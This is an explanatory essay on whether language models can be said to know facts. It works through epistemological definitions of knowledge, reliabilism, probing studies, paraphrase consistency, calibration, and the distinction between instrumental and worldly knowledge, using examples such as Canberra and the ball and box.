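# When can an artificial system be said to know something, and is the disagreement merely verbal?

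## What is being claimed when someone says that a machine knows something?

When asked for the capital of Australia, a chatbot will almost certainly answer "Canberra", and people tend to say that it knows the capital. A statement that someone or something knows a fact is called a knowledge attribution. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge), cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree sharply about whether knowledge attributions to machines are ever literally true. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that every claim that these systems reason, understand or believe has met an equally forceful denial, and that well-informed researchers can look at the same system and come to opposite conclusions.

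The question is difficult partly because someone who says "the chatbot knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia" could mean at least four different things.

### Four readings of the Canberra sentence

The weakest reading is that the system contains the information. Computer scientists often talk this way. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) quote phrases such as "knowledge contained in language models" from the research literature, and they think researchers have used the word "knowledge" rather haphazardly. But an atlas contains the same information about Canberra, and nobody credits an atlas with knowing anything. If the speaker meant only storage, the claim would be true and there would be little to argue about.

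The speaker might instead mean that the system gives the right answer when someone asks, which researchers can test. Fierro and colleagues trace a common method to Petroni and colleagues, who in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Under that method, one successful wording is enough. But models sometimes answer differently when a sentence is reworded. A model may offer "Berlin" for that blank and "Hamburg" for "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __", which leaves it unclear whether the model knows the capital. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* describes a similar, earlier puzzle about IBM's question-answering computer Watson, which could identify Aeolic as a kind of ancient Greek but then replied "Toronto" under the heading "U.S. Cities".

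People apply this loose standard to one another too. Suppose a teacher wants to know how many of her students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The philosopher John Hawthorne pointed out that she will probably just count the ones who answer "Vienna", without asking what grounds they have. Some epistemologists conclude that "know" has a lightweight sense which requires only a true belief, while others think that counting students this way just reflects a loose use of the word. According to *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who accept the lightweight sense also recognise a stronger one, which is the main subject of theories of knowledge. Even the lightweight sense requires a belief, so the teacher is treating each correct answer as a sign of what a student believes. One could dispute whether a chatbot's correct answer is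 a sign of belief too.

On the most demanding reading, the chatbot has the same relation to the fact about Canberra as a person who knows it. Most of the philosophical argument is about this claim, and assessing it requires some account of what that relation is for humans.

Finally, the speaker may be recommending the chatbot as a source, as in "Ask it, it knows its capitals." Fierro and colleagues give this as a reason to care about the question, since people trust those who seem to know things and lose trust in those who seem ignorant of basic facts. But a source can be safe to rely on without knowing anything, as a railway timetable is, and a dishonest witness may know exactly what happened and still be useless as an informant.

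### Knowing that, knowing how and understanding

The Canberra sentence attributes propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. English also uses "know" for acquaintance, as when someone who has lived in Canberra knows the city, and for knowing how to do something, such as drive there. *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the philosopher Gilbert Ryle with bringing scrutiny to the difference between knowing that and knowing how in 1949. Ryle argued against the view that knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts about it, which he called the intellectualist legend.

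Swimming illustrates Ryle's side of the argument. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right, so the beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still sink in the pool. Intellectualists answer that someone who knows how to swim knows the same sort of fact in a practical way, while the beginner has grasped it only by looking. Critics find the idea of knowing a fact in a practical way obscure. Ryle also observed that know-how comes in degrees, whereas nobody partly knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

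The distinction between knowing how and knowing that matters for chatbots because people can observe only how a chatbot performs. It answers some kinds of questions better than others, which looks more like know-how than like a stock of known facts. Someone could grant that a chatbot knows how to answer questions about capitals but deny that it knows what the capitals are.

Understanding is usually harder to get than knowledge of a fact. A person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. *Understanding* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person who understands a subject as grasping how its parts connect, for instance how one event caused or depended on another. Someone who understands Australian politics could explain why the capital is Canberra and not Sydney. Philosophers dispute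 how different understanding and knowledge are. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and noted that nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about the matter denied it. Either way, a critic who shows that a chatbot fails to understand geography has not yet shown that it fails to know where the Australian parliament sits, since a person can know that without understanding much.

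### Truth, belief and justification

Much twentieth-century work on propositional knowledge began from a three-part analysis. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Philosophers call this the traditional analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the analysis of knowledge, the label is something of a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled the analysis out were mainly its critics.

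The truth condition is the least controversial. Nobody knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, however sure they feel, because it isn't.

Belief here means outright belief, something close to having settled the question. Thinking something fairly likely is not enough. A few philosophers doubt that knowledge needs belief at all. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and is convinced that he is guessing. He correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gets most of the other questions right. Radford concluded that Albert had learned his history and never lost it, so he knew the date without believing it. His opponents reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or else that he is too unsure to know. People observing a chatbot are in much the same position as those observing Albert, because they see a long run of right answers and have to decide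 whether there is any belief behind them.

The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he was right but did not know it would. People do not need to be able to argue for a belief to meet the condition. Most people know that five plus five equals ten but could not prove it. Philosophers disagree about what justification does require. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on what is inside the believer, such as her evidence. Externalists allow facts outside her to count as well, including how often her way of forming beliefs produces true ones.

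Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that the three conditions together are not enough. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and he has no idea how many are there.

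Almost all epistemologists accept that cases of this kind refute the three-part analysis. Many have looked for a fourth condition to add, but no repair has won wide acceptance, and some have given up on the idea that knowledge has an analysis. So there is no agreed set of conditions for judging whether a chatbot knows something. But Gettier argued only that the three conditions are not sufficient, and most epistemologists still think that each is necessary. If they are right, a system without beliefs knows nothing, whatever the solution to Gettier's problem.

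### Reliabilism

One influential proposal keeps truth and belief but rethinks the third condition. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, when the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman developed it as an account of justification in 1979. Perception, memory and careful reasoning usually lead to true beliefs, so the beliefs they produce are justified, while those produced by wishful thinking or hunches are not. *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves the required level of reliability vague, but says it is less than perfect and presumably well above one half. David Armstrong, an earlier reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Part of the view's appeal is that the knower need not be able to give reasons.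 In a passage quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, Fred Dretske says he wanted an account that would let a frog, a rat or his dog know things without sophisticated reasoning. Someone might understandably say the same of a machine, but reliabilism still requires belief, which a thermometer lacks even though it is reliable.

Two objections to reliabilism matter for machines. The first is Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it. One day the belief that the President is in New York comes to him. Simple reliabilism counts that belief as justified, which seemed plainly wrong to BonJour. The second is the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman press in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Any belief results from many types of process at once,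 and reliabilists must specify which type has to be reliable. In an example from PhilPapers' *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, the belief that one is looking at a computer comes from visual perception, from visual perception under favourable conditions, and from visual perception at that very place and time. The same problem arises for a chatbot, because its success rate over all questions may differ a good deal from its success rate over questions about capital cities, or over one question in one particular wording.

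### How engineers make a language model

Current chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. A network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces a measure of error.

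Text goes into the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a passage in the training text begins "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Canberra". The training procedure shifts the weights so that "Canberra" gets a higher probability in that position. Engineers repeat this over text from websites, books, articles and computer code that often runs to trillions of words. The trained model generates text by computing a likely next token, adding it to the end of the existing text, and taking the lengthened text as its new input.

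Most models use a design called the transformer. When a transformer processes a token, a mechanism called attention lets it use information from other tokens in the passage. This is how a model can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In the second stage, posttraining, engineers train it on chosen examples of prompts and good responses. They then adjust it, using people's rankings of its answers, to favour responses that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models go through a further stage in which they learn to write out intermediate steps before answering.

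Training produces a very large set of weights that make "Canberra" a likely answer to certain questions. Nobody needs to enter the fact about Canberra as a record in a database. Prediction alone favours whatever people tend to write, including their mistakes, while the rankings can favour accuracy more directly.

Training a system to predict the next token does not rule out its knowing something. A common argument holds that such a system only predicts the next token, so it cannot know or reason about anything. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy because it overlooks posttraining, which shapes the model for purposes other than prediction, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system can do. The training objective does not establish knowledge either, and neither do right answers alone, since a model can be right for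 the wrong reasons, for example because the test questions were in its training text.

It also matters what kind of system the chatbot is. A text-only model is a language model that is trained only on text and takes only text as input, so any connection it has with Canberra comes from what people have written. A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or other sensor data, and may have processed captioned photographs of the city. Engineers can also connect a model to outside tools and databases so that the system can look things up or carry out a task in several steps. If such a system searches the web before it answers, it may get "Canberra" from a page it has just retrieved. The answer is just as correct, even if the fact was never in the model's weights.

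So the truth of the Canberra sentence depends not only on the answer on the screen but also on which conditions knowledge involves and whether a language model can meet them. Perhaps the conditions are the same for a child, a dog and a chatbot, or perhaps the test should vary with the kind of system. A text-only model has never seen a city, which raises the question of whether knowledge of the world requires senses. It is also unclear why human knowledge should set the standard for everything else. The people who argue about these questions may be misunderstanding one another, a risk that Millière and Buckner see in most debates about what language models can do. If the parties simply mean different things by "know", their dispute is merely verbal, and the question is then whether they disagree about anything else.

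## Can a language model meet the usual conditions for knowledge?

A chatbot that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia meets the truth condition. The dispute is over whether the model believes its answer and whether it has any justification for it. To test for either, researchers must first decide what belief and justification would be in a neural network. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from epistemology and rewrote each one so that researchers could apply it to a language model.

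### Five definitions of knowledge for models

Most of the definitions involve belief. For Fierro and colleagues, a model believes a proposition p if it assigns high confidence to p relative to the alternatives. The comparison is needed because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. For example, a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia must be much more confident in Canberra than in Sydney or Melbourne.

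| Definition, and the philosopher they cite for it | A model knows p if and only if | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false | Answer correctly and confidently about p and its consequences, without contradicting p elsewhere |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference to p is at least partly interpretable | Give an answer that researchers can trace to training text stating p, or to sound steps of reasoning |
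| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | Contain something from which researchers can read off what it knows |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, the model believes p, and only an aim at truth causes the belief | Reach the answer from information that it can tell is reliable, and not by guessing |
| Predictive accuracy (J. L. Austin) | the model probably knows p, and probably knows the relevant consequences of p, in the true-belief sense | Get p and most of its relevant consequences right |

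The true-belief definition uses an unusually strict idea of belief. Sartwell held that knowledge is just true belief, and he excluded lucky guesses by arguing that a real belief must belong to a system of related beliefs. Read literally, the formula requires a person to believe every consequence of what she believes. Nobody does, so people would know almost nothing. In practice, researchers could check only a sample of consequences. The predictive definition is less strict. Fierro and colleagues suggest in their formal version that the chance of the model believing a relevant consequence should be above some threshold, such as 0.95.

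The definition that treats knowledge as basic works least well for language models. If the whole model counts as its own knowledge bank, it knows whatever it outputs, including falsehoods, so knowing something is no different from saying it. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition in that form. A separate component that held only known facts would be more interesting, but in 2024 they knew of nobody who had found one.

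A model can know a fact under one of these definitions but not under another. Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, as one would expect if it believed they were mammals. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not meet the true-belief definition. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals and explained that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of them. Fierro and colleagues therefore credited it with justified knowledge. They also credited it with knowledge under the predictive definition, because most mammals do not lay eggs.

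Many people would answer as Llama-3 did. Someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that mammals generally don't, and can still know that a platypus is a mammal. So the contradiction may reflect the test's strict interpretation of ordinary generalisations more than the model's beliefs.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers, recruited through mailing lists and contacts at universities. About half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. They read an invented story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with everyday-language versions of the five definitions.

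Both groups leaned towards the virtue definition, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. Justified true belief also had fairly good support, at 47% and 57%. Most people in both groups rejected the idea that knowledge is basic. The groups disagreed about true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. The predictive definition is close to how engineers test models, but 60% of philosophers rejected it and computer scientists were split. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement put some people off.

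The survey's next questions were about non-humans and language models. The remaining respondents in each group were undecided, found the question unclear or chose another answer.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Can non-human entities know? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for non-humans? | 33% different, 30% the same | 44% different, 34% the same |
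| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Can language models have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Far more philosophers denied knowledge to current models than to non-humans in general, so most of the sceptics were not simply reserving knowledge for people. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two professions disagree about models because they define knowledge slightly differently. That may be part of the explanation, since a model has fewer conditions to meet if true belief is enough for knowledge. But both groups were fairly comfortable with the virtue and justification definitions, and we cannot tell from group totals whether the people who accepted the true-belief definition were the same people who said that models know. The sample was also small and self-selected, and the answers date from 2024.

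### What would count as a model's belief?

One candidate for belief is a disposition to assert. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, offers a rough model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. It believes something because it is inclined to say it, and it is inclined to say it because of its training. The statement does not have to express some earlier state. On this view, a model disposed to answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia believes that Canberra is the capital. But people and chatbots can both be disposed to say things they don't believe. If a user asks a chatbot to write lines for a character who thinks the capital is Sydney, it will write them. So anyone who holds this view has to say which circumstances count, presumably those in which someone asks a sincere question.

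Another candidate for belief is an internal state that tracks the truth and guides what the model writes. Millière and Buckner describe four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for such a state in 2024. It should be mostly accurate and logically consistent, and researchers should be able to identify it with the same method whatever the subject. The model must also use it to produce its output, because information that a network holds but doesn't use is not something the model believes.

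Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs to neural networks. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, which makes the belief dispositional. It is occurrent when it is active in her mind. According to Chalmers, a network's weights would encode its dispositional beliefs, while occurrent ones would be in its activations, the temporary patterns of activity as it processes a piece of text. So if a model has a belief about Canberra, the weights encode it even when the model isn't processing any text.

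Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the evidence that language models have internal representations is quite strong. To look for these, researchers first train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a feature from the model's activations, such as whether a word is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it, so researchers then edit the activations and see how the output changes. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" after "I ate these". If researchers change the encoding of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein report that interventions like this have found representations that models use, both of grammatical number and of factual associations. They also cite research on Anthropic's Claude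 3.5 Haiku that traced how the model combined separately stored facts to answer a question. The same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, which is hard to explain if the model has only learned which strings of words follow which others.

Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts are mostly about action. On many accounts, believing something partly means being disposed to act in ways that would achieve one's goals if the belief were true, so a system without stable goals would have no beliefs. The same worry arises for interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that writing text can count as acting, and they find it hard to dismiss the coding agents that now plan and carry out long programming tasks. But a user sets such an agent's goals, and each session begins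 without memory of the last. Its training may also have produced competing tendencies rather than a clear set of aims.

In their view, models' sensitivity to rewording is potentially the most serious threat. They suggest two replies. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. This might preserve the claim that there are beliefs, but someone who says that the chatbot knows its capitals is usually talking about the product, not a single conversation. The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes writes things it doesn't believe. Anyone who says this needs a way of finding the beliefs that doesn't depend on what the model writes, because otherwise any inconsistency could be explained as a lie.

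So far researchers have struggled to find one. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods for training probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. The probes may just be poor instruments, so these failures do not show that models lack beliefs, but they leave the reply about lying with little support.

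The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. This raises a further objection, because a model's weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do adjust to what they read within a conversation, so they could have occurrent beliefs even if the fixed representations in their weights are not beliefs. That answer leaves the Canberra example in doubt, because the fact about Canberra is in the weights. A user might talk a model out of it for one conversation, but the next would start from the same weights.

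To avoid the argument about minds, Chalmers proposes that researchers look for "generalized propositional attitudes", which resemble beliefs and goals but do not require a mind. Even a thermostat might have these, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another one. He is not claiming that the thermostat knows how warm the room is. To get from such states to knowledge, someone would have to argue that knowledge, or a special kind of it, requires nothing more.

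### How stable are the answers?

Several groups have tested whether language models change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave the same answer to every wording for about 70–85% of questions. Only a minority of the models were consistent nearly all the time. Those figures don't measure whether the answers were right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using 13 models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Many individual answers flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases. Overall accuracy usually changed only a little, since flips in one direction can offset flips in the other.

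Faghih and colleagues think that models often have the underlying knowledge but retrieve it unreliably, because models frequently answer at least one version of a question correctly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) likewise treats a correct answer that fails under rewording as a sign that the model may know the fact but be unable to give it consistently. People have similar lapses, as when someone forgets a name and remembers it a minute later. But one right answer out of several is weak evidence when guessing is easy. A model that picked at random from four options would get at least one of five wordings right about 76% of the time. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open question, such as where a minor poet was born, so one right answer there is better evidence that the model has the knowledge.

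*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to Sartwell's idea that beliefs belong to systems. The study covered 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. It used the models' internal representations to estimate how well a belief in each statement held up alongside related beliefs, then compared these estimates with how much the beliefs moved when someone repeatedly challenged the model in conversation. Among statements that a model had held with similar confidence, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

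A model can affirm two statements with equal confidence yet hold one more firmly than the other. Human beliefs vary in roughly the same way, and this variation is a reason to attribute belief fact by fact. A model might, by any reasonable standard, believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have no settled belief about where some small town is.

### Does a model have reasons?

Even if the model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, a sceptic can say that the belief is not justified. As Cappelen and Dever describe the objection, a language model has no senses with which to find out how things are, so it has no evidence, and without evidence it cannot have justified beliefs or knowledge. They reply that it does have evidence, though perhaps of an unfamiliar kind.

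Cappelen and Dever begin with the reasons that models give for their answers. They received an answer from ChatGPT that the Velvet Underground had influenced punk rock, supported by a description of the band's distorted guitars, taboo subjects and links with Andy Warhol. They say this is, on the face of it, a substantial justification. But a model can write equally fluent reasons for a false answer, and those reasons may have played no part in producing the answer. Cappelen and Dever recognise the worry that this is only the appearance of justification.

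If a user tells ChatGPT what colour her car is and then asks it for the colour, its evidence is what she said. Its evidence is harder to identify when it says that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia and nobody in the conversation has told it so. Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the training text told it, because the model does not understand English while it is being trained, and text cannot tell anything to a system that doesn't understand it. They add that a trained model knows some things that were never in the text and rejects some things that were.

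Cappelen and Dever base their own proposal on an analogy with grammar. Fluent speakers can usually tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, even if it is nonsense and they couldn't state the rule. This ability comes from long exposure to the language and an inherited capacity to learn from it, and it gives them evidence about grammar. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a model's inclination to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" may similarly be evidence that Ulaanbaatar is the capital. The inclination may work rather like perception for the model, though it would not be evidence for a person. They allow that it might be evidence only in an extended sense of the word.

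The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks. What is grammatical in a language depends largely on how its speakers are inclined to talk, so their inclinations are bound to be a good guide to it. But the capital of Mongolia does not depend on how anyone is inclined to finish a sentence. The proposal also implies that a model has evidence for everything it believes, including a birthplace it has made up, because the inclination to say something both produces the belief and supports it. Cappelen and Dever could answer that only strong inclinations are good evidence. That would help if strong inclinations tend to go with true answers, which would have to be measured.

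Fierro and colleagues would look for justification by tracing an answer to a training document or checking the steps of the model's reasoning. If researchers trace the answer "Canberra" to a reliable encyclopaedia, they have a good reason to accept it. An internalist about justification would say that the researchers have this reason but the model doesn't.

### Reliability and the choice of process

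A reliabilist can leave aside whether the model has reasons and ask only whether a reliable process produced its belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly names 19 of 20 capitals but only 8 of 20 birthplaces of obscure people. Suppose also that knowledge requires a process that is right at least 80% of the time. Whether the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia then depends on which process we count. It passes if the process is answering questions about capitals (95% right), but fails if the process is answering factual questions of both kinds (67.5% right).

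If the process is next-token prediction, it produced all 40 answers, of which 27 (67.5%) were right, so the model does not know the capital of Australia, even though it got nearly every capital right. If the process is answering questions about capitals, the success rate is 95% and the model does know. The model and its answer are the same in both cases, and only the description of the process has changed. This is Conee and Feldman's generality problem.

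"Next-token prediction" seems too broad, because its success rate depends on what the tester asks. At the same invented success rates, if she asked about 180 capitals and 20 birthplaces, the model would get 179 of 200 answers right, or 89.5%, and would count as knowing. If she asked about 20 capitals and 180 birthplaces, it would get 91 right, or 45.5%, and would not. But surely whether a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia does not depend on how many minor poets' birthplaces it is asked about. Next-token prediction also produces stories and jokes, for which a rate of true answers makes little sense.

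But a description of the process can also be too narrow. If the model always replies "Canberra" to one wording of the question, the process of answering that wording is perfectly reliable, even if the model picked up the correct answer by accident. If the process is described this narrowly, any true answer that a model always repeats comes from a perfectly reliable process, and the reliability condition no longer excludes luck.

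A reliabilist might try to choose the description that fits the mechanism inside the model. Fierro and colleagues point to research that tries to distinguish the mechanisms a model uses to recall facts from those it uses to guess. If the model recalled the capitals but guessed most of the birthplaces, there would be good reason to score the two separately, whatever mix of questions the tester had chosen. It might also have recalled some of the eight birthplaces it got right, in which case it could know those and have been lucky with the others. Researchers can inspect a neural network far more completely than a living brain, so this approach may be more practical for models than for people. They would still have to decide how finely to divide the mechanisms, so the approach would reduce the generality problem without eliminating it.

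Even a very reliable model could, like BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, have no reason to think that it is reliable. It would be in a better position than Norman if something in it indicated which of its answers to trust.

### Accuracy, fabrication and confidence

Measurements of factual accuracy are evidence about the truth condition and, for a given class of questions, about reliability. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests in several subjects, including graduate-level science. Lucky guessing can't easily explain such scores. But a high score on a mixed test is little evidence about any particular answer, and the flips that Faghih and colleagues found can leave an overall score almost unchanged.

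Fabricated answers, which researchers call hallucinations, include invented events, wrong dates and references to works that do not exist. *Hallucination-R1* lists several causes that earlier studies have proposed, including gaps and biases in the training data, out-of-date information and overconfidence when the model generates text. A false answer is never knowledge, but for a reliabilist, false answers also cast doubt on whether the true ones are knowledge if the same process produces both. If a model arrives at "Canberra" in the same way that it arrives at made-up birthplaces, its correct answer looks more like luck.

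Fabrication has less bearing on belief, because a false belief is still a belief. Cappelen and Dever think it is a fallacy to infer that a system lacks mental capacities because it performs poorly. Children make things up and adults remember events that never happened, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. This is a good answer to someone who points to a model's errors, but it is less convincing against inconsistency. If a person named a different birthplace every time someone asked, we would probably say that she had no belief about where she was born.

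A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the invented example, a well-calibrated model would be about 95% confident in its answers about capitals and 40% confident in those about birthplaces. If it were equally confident about both, its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fierro and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Jiang and colleagues that researchers might use a calibrated model's probabilities as the justification that separates knowledge from mere belief. Calibration would also give Cappelen and Dever the link they need between the strength of an inclination and the truth of an answer.

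It is not clear, however, that anyone can measure a model's confidence in a fact. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 argument by Keeling and Street that the three main methods are all unreliable. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, but it generates its reply with some randomness. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs, but the count depends on settings such as temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. Or they can look at the probability that the network computes for its answer, but that is the probability of one wording, and many wordings can express the same fact. A model might divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and none of the three figures would be its confidence that Canberra is the capital.

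A good calibration score would still show that some measurable quantity goes up when the model is more likely to be right. A reliabilist could use that quantity to pick out a class of answers that are mostly true. But calling it the model's confidence in a fact assumes that the model has beliefs, and a calibration score cannot show that it does.

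## Is there a kind of knowledge that fits machines?

The definitions that Fierro and colleagues tested all apply conditions drawn from human knowledge to language models. In *From task structures to world models* (2023; published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul, both at Yale, instead grant that a model knows things in its own way, and ask how that relates to the way people know them. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which a system has through its ability to perform tasks. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", the kind that people ordinarily have of the things around them.

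### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Worldly knowledge depends on a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and helps its owner predict and plan. A street map preserves structure. If the library is between the station and the park, its mark on the map is between theirs. Yildirim and Paul say a world model must also capture how things cause changes in one another, which a street map does not. Their examples of what a world model can represent include objects with shapes and physical properties, places that one can move through, and agents with beliefs and desires.

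Someone who wonders whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball can picture both and notice which one topples. The article's glossary gives a necessary condition for worldly knowledge. A subject S has worldly knowledge that P only if P is about things and processes in the real world and S uses its world model to grasp what P is about. Yildirim and Paul say that worldly knowledge is what epistemologists have been analysing all along, so truth, belief and justification still apply to it. Animals build their world models largely through sensory contact, but the glossary entry does not mention senses, so it leaves open whether a text-only model could have worldly knowledge.

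The glossary defines instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. For a language model, these include performing tasks across a wide range of subjects and replying sensibly to ordinary questions. A model with these general abilities demonstrates instrumental knowledge of a particular proposition when it can also infer that proposition, without special help, in response to a prompt. It does not have to be right every time. A chatbot that answers most questions well and says that the capital of Australia is Canberra has instrumental knowledge of that fact.

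Yildirim and Paul think that these abilities come from learning to infer the task from the text. Ordinary writing contains many tasks along with their solutions. For example, a summary usually follows a long post and the abbreviation "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and a French sentence next to an English one is often its translation. A network that can infer from the preceding text that a summary is due will predict the next words better than one that can't, so training on prediction may favour networks that infer the task. Researchers at OpenAI speculated along these lines in 2019. After training, a user's question provides the same sort of cue, and the task the model infers affects which words it predicts.

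A set of abilities sounds like know-how, but the system is supposed to have propositional knowledge, and the glossary doesn't explain how abilities amount to that. Its entry for instrumental knowledge requires truth and success over a wide range of tasks, but not belief or justification. The success requirement excludes a lucky guess by a system that usually fails. This standard is close to the one engineers apply when they score a model's answers.

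### The ball and the box

To illustrate the difference, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. They asked ten times, and each time it correctly chose the ball on the box. When they asked ten times about a sphere and a cube instead, GPT-4 wrongly answered eight times that it is easier to balance the cube on the sphere.

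The two questions describe nearly the same physical situation, so anyone who answers by picturing the objects should get both right. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have inferred that its task was to compare the plausibility of two phrases, and then compared them using patterns in how their words occur together in text. This method would work for common phrases but be less accurate for rarer ones, such as those about spheres and cubes. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 worked out what kind of answer the question called for without using any model of how objects balance.

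Two prompts can illustrate this explanation but aren't enough to establish it. GPT-4 may have represented the physics but failed to use it when the wording was unusual. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test many pairs of questions with the same physics but different wording, and ideally examine the network's activations. The result is also from 2023, so newer models may answer the question correctly.

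Whichever explanation is right, the example is a problem for the definition. GPT-4 counts as instrumentally knowing that a ball on a box is easier to balance, because it infers this when asked, but not as knowing the same thing about a sphere on a cube, because it usually infers the opposite. A person may likewise know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but not that Samuel Clemens did, because she doesn't know that they were the same man. GPT-4, however, would presumably have said, if asked, that a ball is a sphere. If a system's knowledge depends on the choice of words, it seems to have learned something about sentences rather than a proposition, which is supposed to stay the same however one words it.

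Yildirim and Paul could answer that an ability counts as knowledge only if it works across a range of wordings. That would make the definition more plausible, but GPT-4 might then fail to know even that a ball on a box is easier to balance, which is the glossary's example of instrumental knowledge.

### How much of the world does a model need?

A system could have a lot of instrumental knowledge and very little worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul offer machine translation as a plausible case. Most progress in machine translation has come from better statistics rather than from programs that analyse what sentences mean. A language model may have learned how words, phrases and paragraphs in one language correspond to those in another, and may translate well on that basis without representing the physical things that either text describes.

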